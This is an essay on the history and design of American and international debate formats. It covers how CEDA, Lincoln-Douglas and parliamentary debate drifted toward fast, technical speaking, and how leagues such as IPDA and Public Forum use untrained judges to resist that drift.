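Some Public Forum teams have responded with a theory argument against paraphrasing itself. They propose a rule that debaters must read quoted text, because paraphrases hide misstatements and take too long to check. These complaints are reasonable, but a team can make the argument without finding anything false. It only has to show that its opponents paraphrased, which the league allows. In a formal challenge, by contrast, the accuser needs proof and can lose the round.

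The paraphrasing team can reply that it followed the published rules, that it will show the marked lines to anyone, and that the format is for listeners who don't want to hear eight cards in a row. A lay judge would probably agree, but a tabula rasa judge may have to vote against a team that forgot to reply. Stoa advises its debaters to argue evidence violations in a similar order, from the rule to the violation to the penalty, but the rule is one the league has written. The penalty in Stoa's example is also milder. If one side's card has no date, the judge should consider the other side's evidence more credible.

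If teams stop paraphrasing for fear of losing this way, they will go back to reading cards. This would make misstatements easier to catch, but speeches would sound more like policy debate, which Public Forum's founders wanted to avoid.

The High School International Public Debate Association, which encourages tournaments to use judges from outside debate, does not use cards. Opponents strike topics from a list of five until one remains, and usually have 30 minutes to prepare. They can consult files, books, teammates and coaches during that time, but may take only handwritten notes into the round. They cannot use phones or laptops, or read evidence aloud, so they have to memorise or paraphrase it. For a serious violation, the judge should automatically award the win to the opponent.

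This makes clipping impossible and greatly reduces the value of a large research team, since debaters can use only what they remember or can write down by hand. But neither side can prove what a source says. If one debater claims that a study predicts thousands of hospital closures and the other denies that the study exists, the judge has only their statements to go on. The league recommends giving a close round to the better speaker, so a debater who confidently invents evidence could make the round close and then win it by sounding better.

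British Parliamentary debaters also argue without cards. They learn the motion only shortly before speaking, so they rely mostly on general knowledge. An informed judge may notice a false claim about a well-known event but is less likely to catch a false but obscure statistic. Judges can protect themselves by giving little weight to any figure on which an argument depends entirely, though this also penalises debaters who remembered the figure correctly.

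## Slower leagues that kept expert judges

Besides removing printed evidence from the room, leagues have tried to slow debates down by changing the topic, the preparation time and the length of speeches. Three American formats made these changes and drew their judges mainly from coaches and former debaters, either from the start or later on. Within about twenty years, people in or around each format were describing debates like those its founders had wanted to escape.

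| Format | Start | Main changes from policy debate | Early dated sign of a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA | 1971 | Cross-examination, then topics about values | About 1990 |
| High school Lincoln-Douglas | First national title in 1980 | One debater a side, topics about values | 1998 |
| National Parliamentary Debate Association (NPDA) | Early 1990s | New topic every round, 20 minutes to prepare, no reading of evidence | 2008 |

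The dates in the last column are probably late, because people tend to complain about a change only once it has become common.

### CEDA and the circuit it left

Coaches argued about fast delivery before CEDA existed. In December 1966 the American Forensic Association, a professional body for debate coaches, voted to take over the National Debate Tournament (NDT) from the military academy at West Point, which had stopped hosting it. Ziegelmueller, the association's president that year, recalls opponents saying that the tournament encouraged rapid delivery and overemphasized competition. Supporters replied that somebody would run a national championship anyway, so a professional body might as well oversee it.

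Five years later Jack Howe led a small group of teams away from the NDT circuit. They objected to rapid-fire arguments full of jargon, according to *International Public Debate at a Critical Pedagogical Juncture* (Perez, 2023), a master's thesis that draws on histories by coaches. The new league began in September 1971 as the Southwest Cross Examination Debate Association, according to its constitution (CEDA, 2022), and dropped "Southwest" from its name in May 1974.

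At first, cross-examination was a difference from the older circuit, where negative teams with questions about the plan read out a list for the next affirmative speaker to answer. But the NDT adopted cross-examination in 1976, according to a history from Wake Forest University, and most other tournaments soon followed.

CEDA's topics set it apart for longer. A policy resolution asks what the government should do, while a value resolution asks what is right or more important. An invented example is "equal access to health care matters more than a free choice of doctor". The affirmative then needs no plan, so the negative gets less use out of its files on costs and rival proposals. Treadaway writes in *What is CEDA and How to Join CEDA?* that member schools could vote for separate autumn and spring topics, which would make half a year's research obsolete in January. However, a value topic doesn't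 limit how many arguments a debater can make, and a judge who counts unanswered arguments as true will do so on any topic.

CEDA grew quickly and had overtaken the older circuit by the 1980s. As that circuit shrank, its teams either folded or joined CEDA. Treadaway puts CEDA's membership at more than 200 schools.

As CEDA grew, it took on some of the old circuit's habits. Perez quotes the coach Allan Louden describing CEDA after two decades of steady growth, so around 1990. The strongest teams had begun to prefer competing with one another, as the elite of the NDT had done, and they travelled almost as much. Meanwhile, other schools were leaving for parliamentary debate and NEDA. CEDA may have encouraged the travelling by awarding schools points towards a national ranking for rounds they won at sanctioned tournaments throughout the season.

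By 1995 much of the NDT community had moved to CEDA, and the next year the two circuits adopted a single topic. Teams could then use the same research files for both. Each organisation still holds its own championship, although Missouri State University's guide for prospective students, *Debate for the Spicer Debate Forum!*, calls the change a merger. According to the National Debate Tournament's history, Emporia State was the first to win both titles, in 2013, and Rutgers-Newark won both in 2017.

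CEDA now describes itself as the main national association for policy debate, the format its founders had left. It writes the annual topic with the NDT's committee and the American Debate Association. Missouri State tells applicants that the speeches are much faster than conversation, that the judging is highly specialised, and that many of its most dedicated debaters treat debate like a full-time job.

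It is harder to say how fast CEDA debates had become before 1995, because Southworth's speaking rates come from NDT finals and the accounts of CEDA rest on coaches' impressions, which differ. Simerly wrote in *Speak a new world!*, after the league's first quarter-century, that it had always stressed a balance between analysis, evidence and delivery. Alan Cirlin, who had watched the same league, complained in 1997 of "Too much speed. Too much evidence. Too much jargon" in policy debate. Neither was a neutral witness, since Simerly had served as CEDA's executive secretary and Cirlin was launching a competitor. The schools that left around 1990 are better evidence of a change, because a school gives up more by leaving a league than by complaining about it.

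### Lincoln-Douglas debate

Phillips Petroleum paid for much of the high school league's activity in the 1970s. McCordick (2017), a former high school debater writing in the magazine *America*, says that the executive who could not understand a round at the 1979 national championship complained to the league's executive council, which led to Lincoln-Douglas debate. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Centennial Timeline* dates the event's national debut to 1979, but *LD Turns 30*, an anniversary feature in the league's magazine, *Rostrum*, lists champions starting in 1980. The later date fits McCordick's account better, since the league would have needed time to act on the complaint.

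The first champion, Mary Ambrose of Omaha, had qualified for the 1980 tournament in a public speaking event and entered Lincoln-Douglas because her coaches insisted that she try some form of debate. She had brought her research in her luggage and won by examining how the government financed Social Security, which sounds much like policy debate. Later topics were more abstract, which made a large file of statistics less useful. McCordick gives two examples: whether it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save several, and whether idealism should be valued above pragmatism.

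The speech times also put considerably less time pressure on the affirmative. If the negative makes one point every 30 seconds, its first speech contains 14 points, and the affirmative has about 17 seconds to answer each, compared with 11.5 in high school policy debate. The affirmative is still short of time, though, and gains by talking faster.

A Lincoln-Douglas coach's blog post, *In which we honor Ted Turner Debate* (2026), says that the format worked for a couple of decades before its highest levels became virtually incomprehensible to anyone without training. Steve Davis, the 1999 champion, described a similar timeline to Rostrum. In 1998, he and a friend watched videos of finals from five years earlier and marvelled at how slowly everyone spoke. When he saw a clip from the 2009 national tournament, he could barely understand the speaker.

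The fullest early account is Jason Baldwin's, from January 2003. Baldwin, then a doctoral student in philosophy, had won more titles on the national circuit (the large invitational tournaments to which ambitious teams travel) than anyone else in the format's history, so he could keep up with fast debaters. He reported that many students spoke too fast for a normal educated listener, in strings of jargon and ungrammatical fragments, and that some read out lists of trivial objections written by their coaches, hoping opponents would not have time to answer them all.

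Baldwin also thought the arguments about the topic had got worse. Debaters would claim that one thing caused a second, which caused a third, until the chain ended in something as vague as a loss of "societal welfare". Long chains discouraged people from examining any one link. Policy teams built their nuclear war arguments the same way, but Lincoln-Douglas was supposed to be about values.

Baldwin mainly blamed the judges and the coaches who had hired them. Overworked coaches had handed the judging to college students who had recently been debaters. Many had grown bored with the set topics and preferred unusual arguments and debate theory. Some sold prepared evidence to high school debaters and then judged rounds in which it appeared. Tournaments also let teams rank and strike judges, which kept critics of the new style out of important rounds. One such critic, an acquaintance of Baldwin's,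 volunteered to judge at a large Texas tournament that he had once won, and found that teams had struck him from every panel on the last day.

These changes did not happen everywhere. Baldwin acknowledged that his criticisms might not apply where many of his readers lived. Tammie Peters, writing at about the same time, reported that some schools in her part of the country had stopped teaching policy debate but were comfortable with Lincoln-Douglas, and that people reluctant to judge policy rounds would judge Lincoln-Douglas. Today some local leagues still recruit parents and other community members as judges, and some print an instruction on the ballot to disregard any affirmative plan. On the national circuit, by contrast, plans, kritiks and theory arguments are common. Tara Tedrow, the 2005 champion, thought that Lincoln-Douglas had "morphed into the pseudo-Policy Debate realm" but that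 traditional arguments remained formidable.

Lincoln-Douglas is more informative than CEDA because its fast and slow versions generally use the same topics and speech times. Whatever explains the fast version must therefore be some other difference between the national circuit and local tournaments.

### Parliamentary debate

The NPDA, a college league, went further than CEDA or Lincoln-Douglas in removing what fast debaters relied on. For each round, two teams of two receive a new topic and a side, then have 20 minutes to prepare, according to UC San Diego's *NPDA (team Parliamentary Debate)*. Debaters may not read published evidence aloud. According to UC San Diego, 200 to 250 schools attend at least one tournament a year.

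A format with nothing to quote removes the stacks of cards that fill policy speeches, which in theory should have been an effective remedy. But debaters can still make many short points of their own, and they seem to have brought the methods of policy debate with them. One of UC San Diego's sample topics begins "The United States federal government should", just like the national health insurance resolution, and debaters named their online forum Net-Benefits, after the test judges use to compare two policies.

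Brian Bloss, who debated in the NPDA for Western Kentucky University, told Rostrum that most parliamentary debaters knew how a policy case was structured but not necessarily how to debate values. He and his partners therefore asked for the value standard when it helped them. This sensible tactic shows that a team could still win partly through its choice of decision rule in a format without files.

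The evidence that NPDA debates also became fast is weaker. Perez cites Drake, an IPDA writer who in 2008 gave parliamentary and cross-examination debate as examples of "logic-only oratory". Perez also cites a 2014 thesis by Key, who thought that students in both formats were learning to reason but not to speak to the public. At a 2021 conference panel, a coach complained that IPDA was "devolving" into parliamentary debate. All of these critics were involved with a competing format, and they object to technical argument as much as to speed.

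Technical arguments might do well in debates with little preparation time, such as high school parliamentary debate, because students can learn them in advance and reuse them. One high school league's *Theory Guide* lists the theory arguments that students will meet most often, including topicality, frivolous theory and "specification", the complaint that a plan leaves out an important detail. Two students with 20 minutes to write a plan for national health insurance will almost certainly fail to say which agency would run it, or how it would treat visitors from abroad. An opponent who has memorized the specification argument can use it against this plan and against whatever plan comes up in the next round.

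Research on a particular topic is much less useful when debaters learn the topic 20 minutes before the debate, but theory arguments, which are about the rules, are just as useful. Banning evidence may therefore have made theory arguments relatively more attractive, though nobody seems to have compared how often they come up under different preparation times.

### Competitive pressure, newcomers and judges

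People who watched these formats change usually blame competition, newcomers from the old circuit, or the judges. All of these probably contributed, but they don't explain all three cases equally well.

The explanation that newcomers changed a league fits CEDA best. Jack Rogers, who founded IPDA with Cirlin, recalls that the habits that had made the NDT inaccessible came into CEDA slowly, as programmes from the shrinking NDT circuit looked for somewhere to compete. On this account, CEDA's popularity helped to end its slower style. A slower league can keep its customs while it stays small, but if it draws members from its rivals, it takes in the people whose style it was avoiding.

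John Bredehoft, who debated from 1972 to 1980, commented under McCordick's article that in his experience policy debaters could easily take up other formats, but other debaters could seldom take up policy. If he is right, policy debaters can move into any slower format that offers enough trophies, and the debaters already there can't easily beat them at fast debate.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. Louden's strong teams were already separating themselves from the rest around 1990, some years before most of the NDT community arrived. A steady trickle of NDT teams throughout the 1980s could explain that, but then the newcomers' influence is hard to separate from the members' own wish to win. Howe's original teams had also come from the NDT, so CEDA always had members who knew how to debate the old way.

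The influx explanation fits Lincoln-Douglas much less well. Policy teams did not move to it in large numbers, and many students learned to debate in it, though techniques such as plans and kritiks did cross over. The 2026 blog post attributes the change to computers and the internet, which made evidence easy to gather, and to critical theory arriving from universities. College-age judges and coaches are a likely route for the theory.

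Competitive pressure was present in all three formats, so it doesn't explain the differences well. Students at a local Lincoln-Douglas tournament also want to win. Pressure leads debaters to look for tactics that win rounds, but which tactics do so depends on who is judging.

The judge pool is the best explanation for the gap in speed between national and local rounds. Habig, in *Assisted Rhetorical Suicide*, makes a similar point about policy debate in Ohio, where he coached. He was answering a professor who had watched a round and blamed fast reading for the format's decline. Habig replied that the debaters who race through a final at the Glenbrooks, a large invitational tournament, are probably the same ones who reach the last rounds of the high school league's nationals arguing "at the pace of a small town lawyer". Ohio's state champions had to satisfy both college debaters and community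 judges. If the same students can speak at either pace, the judge explains a fast round better than their training does.

Habig also describes how such a mixture is lost. Policy debate in Ohio was shrinking because it took a lot of money and time, and because the state restricted long school trips. The adults who remained were veterans, many of whom tolerated speed. CEDA sped up while it was growing, and Ohio policy debate was at risk of speeding up while it shrank, so a league's size alone does not explain the change. In both places, judges who would penalise speed were becoming scarcer.

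Habig was defending his own event, and his comparison of the two tournaments is an informed guess. The difference may also come from who attends. Students who like fast debate, and whose schools can pay for travel, choose the national circuit, so judges there may follow debaters' tastes as much as shape them. An organiser could test this by assigning community judges at random to half the rounds of a national-circuit tournament and recording the speeches. That would show how far the same debaters adapt, but measuring the slower effects on who takes part would take several seasons.

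Individual judges can discourage speed only in their own rounds, just as judges who refused to read evidence in the 1970s could influence only theirs. Christopher McNally, who judged his sons' tournaments for eight years, wrote in a comment on McCordick's article that he had rewarded logic and rhetoric while the other judges counted arguments. He blamed judges for perpetuating the problem.

### The defence of the changes

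Many participants do not see a decline. Bryce Pashler, a 1994 semifinalist who later coached several champions, wrote in Rostrum that each generation of debaters thinks it has reached a new intellectual peak while its predecessors think standards have collapsed, and that both are wrong. In the 2003 forum that McGee edited, Snider was more enthusiastic. He took it as a good sign when old debaters returned and found everything changed, and he did not want to return to the decision rules from his student days.

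Bredehoft argued that policy debate had always been for a specialised audience. He thought its greatest value was the research students did, whether or not they won, and asked how many ninth graders outside debate had ever read *The Economist*. He disliked debates about debating, but he thought spreading was a harmless tactic that people gave up as soon as they started work.

Baldwin argues against letting experienced debaters decide what counts as good debating. The strongest case for doing so, as he presents it, is that gymnasts decide what counts as a good dismount and surgeons decide what counts as a good suture. He replies that justice, unlike a suture, is not a technical matter. If only people trained in high school debate could understand a good argument about justice, then John Locke could not have followed it, which Baldwin finds absurd. His reply is persuasive about jargon but less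 so about speed. Locke might have followed the same argument at half the pace, and experienced debaters could say that the fast version is only a compressed one.

There is also a historical argument for tolerance. Perez describes how eighteenth-century American colleges made students dispute in Latin under strict rules of logic. In 1725–26 Harvard's president could hardly get students to turn up, even with fines, and John Quincy Adams noted in 1786 that students despised the exercise. Colleges gradually replaced it with debates in English on questions such as taxation and independence. Few people today would call that a decline, though it must have looked like one to some tutors. But the change made debates easier for outsiders to follow, whereas the later changes in CEDA and Lincoln-Douglas made them harder.

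Members only partly chose these changes. CEDA's schools voted on their topics, but the faster style spread round by round, and many people who disliked it left, which made the remaining membership look more united than the original had been. Cirlin and Rogers, who drew up IPDA's rules in the mid-1990s, had seen what happened to CEDA. Like earlier reformers, they changed the topics and the preparation, but they also wrote into the rules that judges should be people without training in debate.

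## Formats written for untrained judges

Cirlin and Rogers chose untrained judges, a remedy that nobody has to enforce. Suppose a debater reads twelve short objections to national health insurance at 300 words a minute, and the judge is a retired nurse who has never seen a debate. The nurse catches three of them. The other nine don't help the debater, and the opponent can ignore them, because the nurse doesn't keep a flow, the detailed notes that would show a missing answer. Complaining that the opponent published a case 30 minutes before the round instead of 31 wouldn't help either. To win the nurse's vote, the debater has to slow down and talk about health insurance. The league doesn't have to define a conversational speed, count words or hear appeals.

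This works only if a confused judge holds the confusion against the debater. Some may instead blame themselves and assume that a fluent speaker must know the subject. One student debater complained to Perez about untrained judges who had favoured opponents for speaking faster and giving more evidence. The judges also have to stay untrained, although every round they judge gives them practice.

### NEDA and the double loss

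About thirty coaches founded NEDA in the autumn of 1994, after leaving CEDA. It holds eight tournaments a year, mostly in the Midwest. Half of its judges are lay, which in NEDA means only that they are not debate coaches, so a recent college debater could presumably qualify. People join as individuals and the governing body must approve each one, which gives NEDA some protection against an influx like the one that changed CEDA.

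NEDA's judges can also give both teams a loss if neither argues in a way that suits a public advocate. An ordinary ballot requires a winner, even when nobody could follow either side. Suppose that a fast team beats a slow one 60% of the time in front of an experienced judge. Two equally good fast teams each win half of their rounds against each other, so a team that slows down drops from 50% to 40%. If judges give a double loss in a quarter of the rounds between fast teams, each team wins only 37.5%, and slowing down becomes the better choice. In this example, that happens whenever judges give double losses in more than one in five of those rounds.

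The double loss doesn't help when a fast team meets a slow one, because the fast team still wins 60% of those rounds. NEDA needs lay judges for these rounds, since they are more likely to vote for the team they understood. Judges may also be reluctant to use the penalty often enough, because it leaves both teams and their coaches unhappy.

### IPDA

Cirlin and Rogers worked out their format over a week in San Antonio in May 1996, and founded IPDA with Trey Gibson the following year. Its college constitution, as Perez quotes it, sets a ninth-grade minimum for judges, otherwise admits "anyone of reasonable intelligence", and encourages organisers to use undergraduates from their own classes. The High School International Public Debate Association requires Varsity judges to be at least 18 and says their training should cover little more than fairness, running the round and filling in the ballot.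 A coach who has been with IPDA since it began told Perez that Cirlin would ideally have brought in strangers off the street to judge every round.

The opponents strike topics from their list of five, with the negative going first. If the two debaters rank the topics in opposite orders, the remaining topic is the middle choice of both, so neither can easily steer the round towards a prepared case. The affirmative may define the terms as long as this leaves the negative something fair to argue. The negative may offer other definitions only if the affirmative has abused that right. This rule serves much the same purpose as topicality, in language a newcomer can understand.

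Under this system, a tournament with eight preliminary rounds needs 40 topics before the elimination rounds begin, and organisers don't always write good ones. A debater whom Perez calls Moe had to debate "Sanctions are better than negotiating", which he thought favoured the affirmative. A coach who came from parliamentary debate nearly dismissed IPDA as stupid after seeing a national final on whether Winnie the Pooh and Piglet will always be friends.

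IPDA depends on the judge to make piling up arguments useless, because its speech times alone would not slow anyone down. In the high school version, the negative's first speech lasts six minutes and the affirmative then has three to reply. If the negative makes a point every 30 seconds, the affirmative has 15 seconds to answer each one, compared with 11.5 in high school policy debate and about 17 in Lincoln-Douglas. In a league with these speech times and experienced judges, debaters would probably have started speaking fast quite soon.

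### Public Forum and Big Questions

Public Forum began in 2002 as Ted Turner debate, named after the founder of CNN, and borrowed its questioning periods from the network's programme *Crossfire*. Teams of two debate a new resolution every month or two. According to the National Speech & Debate Association, they do not know in advance which side they will argue or whether they will speak first. The winner of a coin toss chooses either a side or a place in the speaking order, and the loser makes the other choice.

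In Public Forum debate, neither team may offer a formal plan, which leaves much less room to argue about what the resolution covers. In autumn 2020, for example, the resolution was that the federal government should enact the Medicare for All Act of 2019. An affirmative team in policy debate could have looked for an obscure plan that nobody had prepared for, but both Public Forum teams had to argue about a bill that anyone could read.

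The speeches last four minutes, then three, then two. With nine minutes of questioning and three minutes of preparation for each team, a round takes at most 41 minutes, about half as long as high school policy debate. The time limits are also easier on debaters, because no team has to answer two long speeches in a row. Still, if each opening speech makes eight points, the first team to rebut has only 30 seconds to answer each one. The second team must also defend its own case against that rebuttal, so if the rebuttal made eight points too, the team has 15 seconds for each.

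A crossfire, in which debaters from both teams question each other at the same time, is lively to watch but favors whoever talks over the other person. Kent (2017), in *Observations of a Law Student Turned Debate Coach*, thinks Public Forum debaters use speed "more as an intimidation tactic" than to make extra arguments, since a faster and more aggressive speaker may get to ask more questions. That is her impression after a season of coaching in Ohio. If she is right, judges who cannot follow fast speech would deter it less than IPDA's founders hoped, because a debater can intimidate an opponent without being understood.

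Public Forum's citizen judges are also expected not to intervene, which even experts find difficult. According to *Public Forum Debate Judging*, the instructions on the ballot are to be a "non-interventional judge" and to assess the quality of the arguments the debaters make. Taken strictly, this is close to tabula rasa judging, and a parent who is judging may feel obliged to accept even an unanswered claim that national health insurance bankrupts every country that adopts it. Experienced judges know that their colleagues set a minimum standard for unanswered claims, but newcomers have only the ballot instructions and must guess whether rejecting an absurd claim counts as intervening.

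Big Questions requires a conversational speed and tone, which is easier to enforce with untrained judges. A speech is too fast if an untrained judge can't follow it, whereas an experienced judge would have to guess what an untrained listener could follow. The rule would probably do little if former debaters judged instead.

### Public Forum on the national circuit

Public Forum has kept its slower style at many local tournaments, but debaters in its most competitive division now speak considerably faster. They also make theory arguments against paraphrasing and expect teams to publish their cases, although neither practice means much to parents who volunteer to judge.

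A reader commenting on Slow Boring, a policy newsletter, says inexperienced parents judge most Public Forum rounds, so arguments from critical theory don't work as a strategy, even nationally. The commenter says different strategies succeed at the Tournament of Champions, which has only about 100 Public Forum teams and different competitors, judges and norms. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it fits the split between fast and slow Lincoln-Douglas.

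Debaters can move between the versions because they know who is judging. A former coach writes in The Free Press that students learn their judge's name a few hours before a round, look up the judge's stated preferences, and slow down if the judge dislikes spreading. That judge enforces the norm as the theory predicts, but only in that round. A team that travels to tournaments with experienced judges still has reason to practise speaking fast.

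*Public Forum*, a guide for people judging the event, also encourages new judges to become more like experienced ones. It includes sample statements in which beginners explain that this is their first time and ask for slow, clear delivery. It then recommends reading other judges' paradigms, and posting one's own after a few rounds. The advice is sensible and should make judges more predictable and probably more confident. But the paradigms they read are full of terms such as reasonability and competing interpretations, and theory arguments might work on a parent who learns to use these terms.

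### IPDA after tournaments moved online

IPDA spread by persuading other organisations to host it. Pi Kappa Delta, one of the country's oldest speech societies, added it to its national tournament in 2014. Phi Rho Pi, the community college association, followed in 2015, and an alliance of East Coast teams tried it in 2018. Each host organises divisions and pairings in its own way. When the pandemic moved tournaments online in 2020, teams no longer had to travel. One coach told Perez about a 12-hour drive to Louisiana that cost her team around $4,000. A former competitor said an average tournament cost $1,500, whereas online ones were often free.

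By 2021 coaches were complaining at a national conference about fast speaking and jargon. One described an online round in which a debater kept interrupting the opponent with points of order, a custom from parliamentary debate that IPDA forbids. Perez heard this discussion and decided to interview people about the problem. Between October 2021 and September 2022 he spoke with 14 people over Zoom, for 53 minutes on average. Ten were coaches, teachers or administrators, and four were current or former competitors. Six came from the Northeast, four from the Southeast, two from the Midwest and two from the West.

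Of the 14 people Perez asked about the state of IPDA, two were negative, four were optimistic and five were uncertain. Perez does not classify the other three. The two critics, Moe and Ariel, were teammates, so they had been to many of the same tournaments and had probably talked about them. They complained about unethical opponents, badly written topics and untrained judges' lack of knowledge. The last complaint is an objection to IPDA's founding idea rather than to any drift away from it.

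The interviews include examples of imported habits. Moe described an opponent who challenged the meaning of "vulnerable" and introduced a framework of "grammatology", a term from French literary theory. Martha, a coach from the Southeast, saw a debater pound the table in approval, as parliamentary debaters do. She was less worried by this than by new organisers who did not know how IPDA normally works, and she wanted older programmes to guide them. Accounts differed on whether kritiks had reached IPDA. Tara, a director of debate in the Northeast, said as far as she knew they had not, though she expected them to. Five days later Moe, who had competed in the same region, asked debaters to stop using them.

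Perez's study cannot show whether IPDA debates became faster, because he recruited people through an email list for coaches and his own contacts and compared no recordings from before and after 2020. The move online may also have made old regional differences more visible. Alex, who has coached in the Southeast since IPDA began, pointed out that the founding generation lives mostly in the South and that regions debate differently. Teams whose styles had diverged over several years could now meet every weekend, and some may have mistaken a regional custom for a new decline.

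Cirlin had expected the danger to come from loyal members. In 2016 he warned against reasonable-sounding proposals to "improve the quality of judging", make the activity more consistent or increase membership, and advised members never to vote on a change at the meeting where someone first suggested it. In the high school association, three quarters of voting members must take part in a vote on an amendment and three quarters of those must approve it, so a change needs the support of at least 56% of them. Perez thinks this kind of resistance is misguided, since new programmes invigorated IPDA and online tournaments let poorer teams take part. Those benefits are real, but they don't show whether an ordinary listener can still follow a round. Strict amendment rules also do little to stop habits that spread without a vote.

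### How lay judges become experienced ones

Martha describes a more basic problem, which would exist even if no teams came from other leagues. A volunteer at the national tournament may judge eight preliminary rounds between individuals, five between teams, and then some elimination rounds. By the end of three days, she says, "You've got an expert judge!" The volunteer may still know little jargon or theory, but is no longer new to debate.

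New judges are hard to find. Martha says she can't expect a host college to find her 74 judges for four hours on a Sunday after the spring holiday. Tournaments therefore use coaches, former debaters and students who have been eliminated. The late rounds, which decide the title, probably have the most experienced judges, because everyone still available by then has been judging all weekend. A league that wants untrained judges would need to limit how many rounds each person may judge and recruit far more people.

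Many debaters would still rather have experienced judges. Moe, Ariel and Carl, another former competitor, valued feedback from experienced judges, and Carl said he did not value lay judging at all. Three coaches or administrators wanted a mixture, while the five who defended lay judges most firmly were all coaches or teachers. Perez summarises this as a preference for mixed pools, but six against five in a sample like his is close to an even split. Students want to know why they lost, and a lay judge may only be able to tell them that the other speaker was more convincing. They may hear the same from strangers after college, but it does not help them much in preparing for the next tournament.

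Ariel's best experience was with a judge who had been a prosecutor, in a round about whether the Attorney General was being too soft in investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Ariel calls him an expert judge but describes only his legal expertise, and a judge can know a lot about the topic without knowing anything about competitive debate. Leagues that want informed decisions without jargon could recruit more people like this, though IPDA's changing topics make it hard to match them to rounds.

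### What untrained judges may get wrong

People who have never judged a debate are still sensitive to good arguments, as Bunker's students were. But the students were less sensitive when one of her two speakers talked faster, and rhetorical techniques swayed the human judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment. So delivery probably makes lay judges somewhat less accurate without making their votes meaningless. IPDA openly accepts some of this inaccuracy, since its high school rules recommend giving close rounds to the better speaker.

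These experiments differ greatly from a school tournament. Bunker's listeners heard one recorded speech with no reply, so her results cannot show whether untrained judges favour the side that speaks last. They are also weak evidence about gender, since the difference between her male and female speakers may come from the recordings. A better test would have several men and women deliver the same speeches, arguing both sides in both speaking orders, in front of trained and untrained judges.

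Judges' existing opinions matter more in Public Forum than they would if sides were assigned, because teams toss a coin for the choice of side. Suppose that parents in one town, all else being equal, vote for the side opposing Medicare for All 55% of the time. The team that wins the toss can choose that side. If the tournament assigned sides, every team could argue each side three times in six rounds, and the bias would largely cancel out. With a coin toss, about one team in nine will win no more than one toss in six rounds. WIAA, which runs a state school tournament, has Public Forum teams toss a coin every time, while in its other debate events two teams that meet again in the elimination rounds switch sides. Leagues could estimate the effect from their own results if they recorded who won each toss.

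It is less clear how often untrained and experienced judges disagree. Coaches have argued about it for decades, and Cox and House compared the two groups in the *CEDA Yearbook* in 1991, in an article meant to get beyond "name calling". None of the coaches Perez quotes mentions a measured rate. A high rate could also be misleading, because experienced judges may often disagree with each other too. If experienced judges voted for the better argument 80% of the time and untrained judges 65% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, an experienced judge and an untrained one would agree in 59% of rounds. Two experienced judges would agree in only 68%.

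Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three untrained judges would be right 72% of the time, five 76%, and seven 80%, the same as the one experienced judge. This could be practical at a university, where a class of students costs less than a coach for the weekend. But the calculation assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If one debater sounds more confident, all seven may make the same mistake, and a larger panel will only make the wrong decision look more certain. Larger panels therefore protect against inattentive or eccentric judges much better than against a debater who has learned what most people fall for.

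### Panels with both kinds of judge

Using both experienced and untrained judges seems natural if the first group rewards complexity and the second rewards polish. Kenneth, a college administrator who has followed IPDA from the start, told Perez that a mixture makes better debaters because they have to adapt to whoever is judging. Mark, a coach in the West, recruits former debaters, colleagues, members of a public speaking club, a pastor and the parents of past competitors. Habig observed that Ohio's state champions had to satisfy both college debaters and community judges, which also suggests that debaters can learn to adapt.

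But the effect depends on how a tournament uses the mixture. Suppose a fast, technical style wins an experienced judge's vote 70% of the time and an untrained judge's 30% of the time, and a very plain style does the reverse. A compromise, with few arguments and no jargon but careful answers, wins either vote 55% of the time. If the judges vote independently, a debater's chances of winning the round are as follows.

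| Who is judging | Technical style | Compromise | Plain style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced judge | 70% | 55% | 30% |
| One untrained judge | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| One judge, equally likely to be either | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Two experienced judges and one untrained | 62% | 57% | 38% |
| One experienced judge and two untrained | 38% | 57% | 62% |

A mixed pool makes the compromise the best choice only when debaters don't know which kind of judge they will face. If they learn their judge's name beforehand, they can match the technical or plain style to the judge and win 70% each time, which is roughly what the former coach in *The Free Press* describes. So published preferences, which help debaters adapt, may also remove the reason to find a style that works for everybody.

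Three-judge panels, which WIAA uses in its elimination rounds, have a similar problem. With two experienced judges and one untrained judge, a debater does best by appealing to the experienced judges and ignoring the other. Replacing one coach on a panel with a parent may therefore not change how debaters argue. With one judge of each kind and a separate point for each vote, a debater who compromises between the two earns an average of 1.1 points, while one who appeals to only one judge earns 1.0, so debaters have a reason to address both. Tournaments would have to accept split decisions to use this scoring, and most want a single winner.

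The numbers are invented, and a weaker compromise would change some of the results. If it won only 48% of votes from either kind of judge, for example, debaters would do better to gamble on one extreme even when they did not know who was judging. Whether a good compromise exists has to be tested, and the answer may differ between topics. Leaving out the technical detail could do a lot of harm to a debate about hospital payment rates but might do almost none to one about a free choice of doctor.

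Samuel, a college debate director in the Northeast whom Perez interviewed, struggled to find enough lay judges for his tournament, so he gave each round an official judge and a panel of students from his classes. An organiser could turn this format into an experiment by recording both decisions in every round, which would show how often the two kinds of judge disagree. The organiser could also tell some debaters that only the official judge's vote counted, others that only the students' did, and the rest that both did, then compare recordings of their speeches. The comparison would show whether facing both kinds of judge changes how people argue, or only whom they try to please.

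## Formats that define an imagined listener and score delivery

Samuel needed students on his panels because he could not find enough lay judges. Two international championships instead deal with the shortage by using experienced judges and telling them to decide as an ordinary person would.

The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) uses the British Parliamentary format. Over 320 teams took part in the latest championship, which ended in Sofia in January 2026, according to Achte Minute's *Sydney und Belgrade gewinnen WUDC 2026* (2026). Each debate has four teams of two, with two teams on each side. The teams learn the motion 15 minutes beforehand and prepare without coaches or the internet. The sides then alternate for eight seven-minute speeches. Judges rank the teams from first to fourth, so each team also competes against the other team on its side.

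National teams of secondary school students compete at the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC). Three speakers on each side give eight-minute speeches, and then one of the first two gives a four-minute reply. No country uses this as its standard format. *Notes for Adjudicators* (Erskine, Dixon and colleagues, 1995) calls it a blend of rules from different nations.

### The ordinary intelligent voter

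*The World Universities Debating Championships Debating and Judging Manual*, first compiled for the 2015 championship, asks judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter". Organisers overhauled it in 2021 and have amended it since, most recently for the Sofia championship. The details below come from the 2015 edition.

The voter has no opinion on the motion yet and wants to decide how to vote. He or she reads newspapers often and in depth but does not read technical journals. According to the manual, the voter would know that Syria is in the Middle East and that Russia is a major oil producer, but not the details of Iraqi troop movements. In a debate on national health insurance, a speaker could assume the voter knows that Canada has a public system, but would have to explain "adverse selection". Even a judge who is an economist and understands the term perfectly should discount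 an argument that relies on it without explanation. The manual tells judges to be bold about this, because crediting such arguments is unfair to the other teams.

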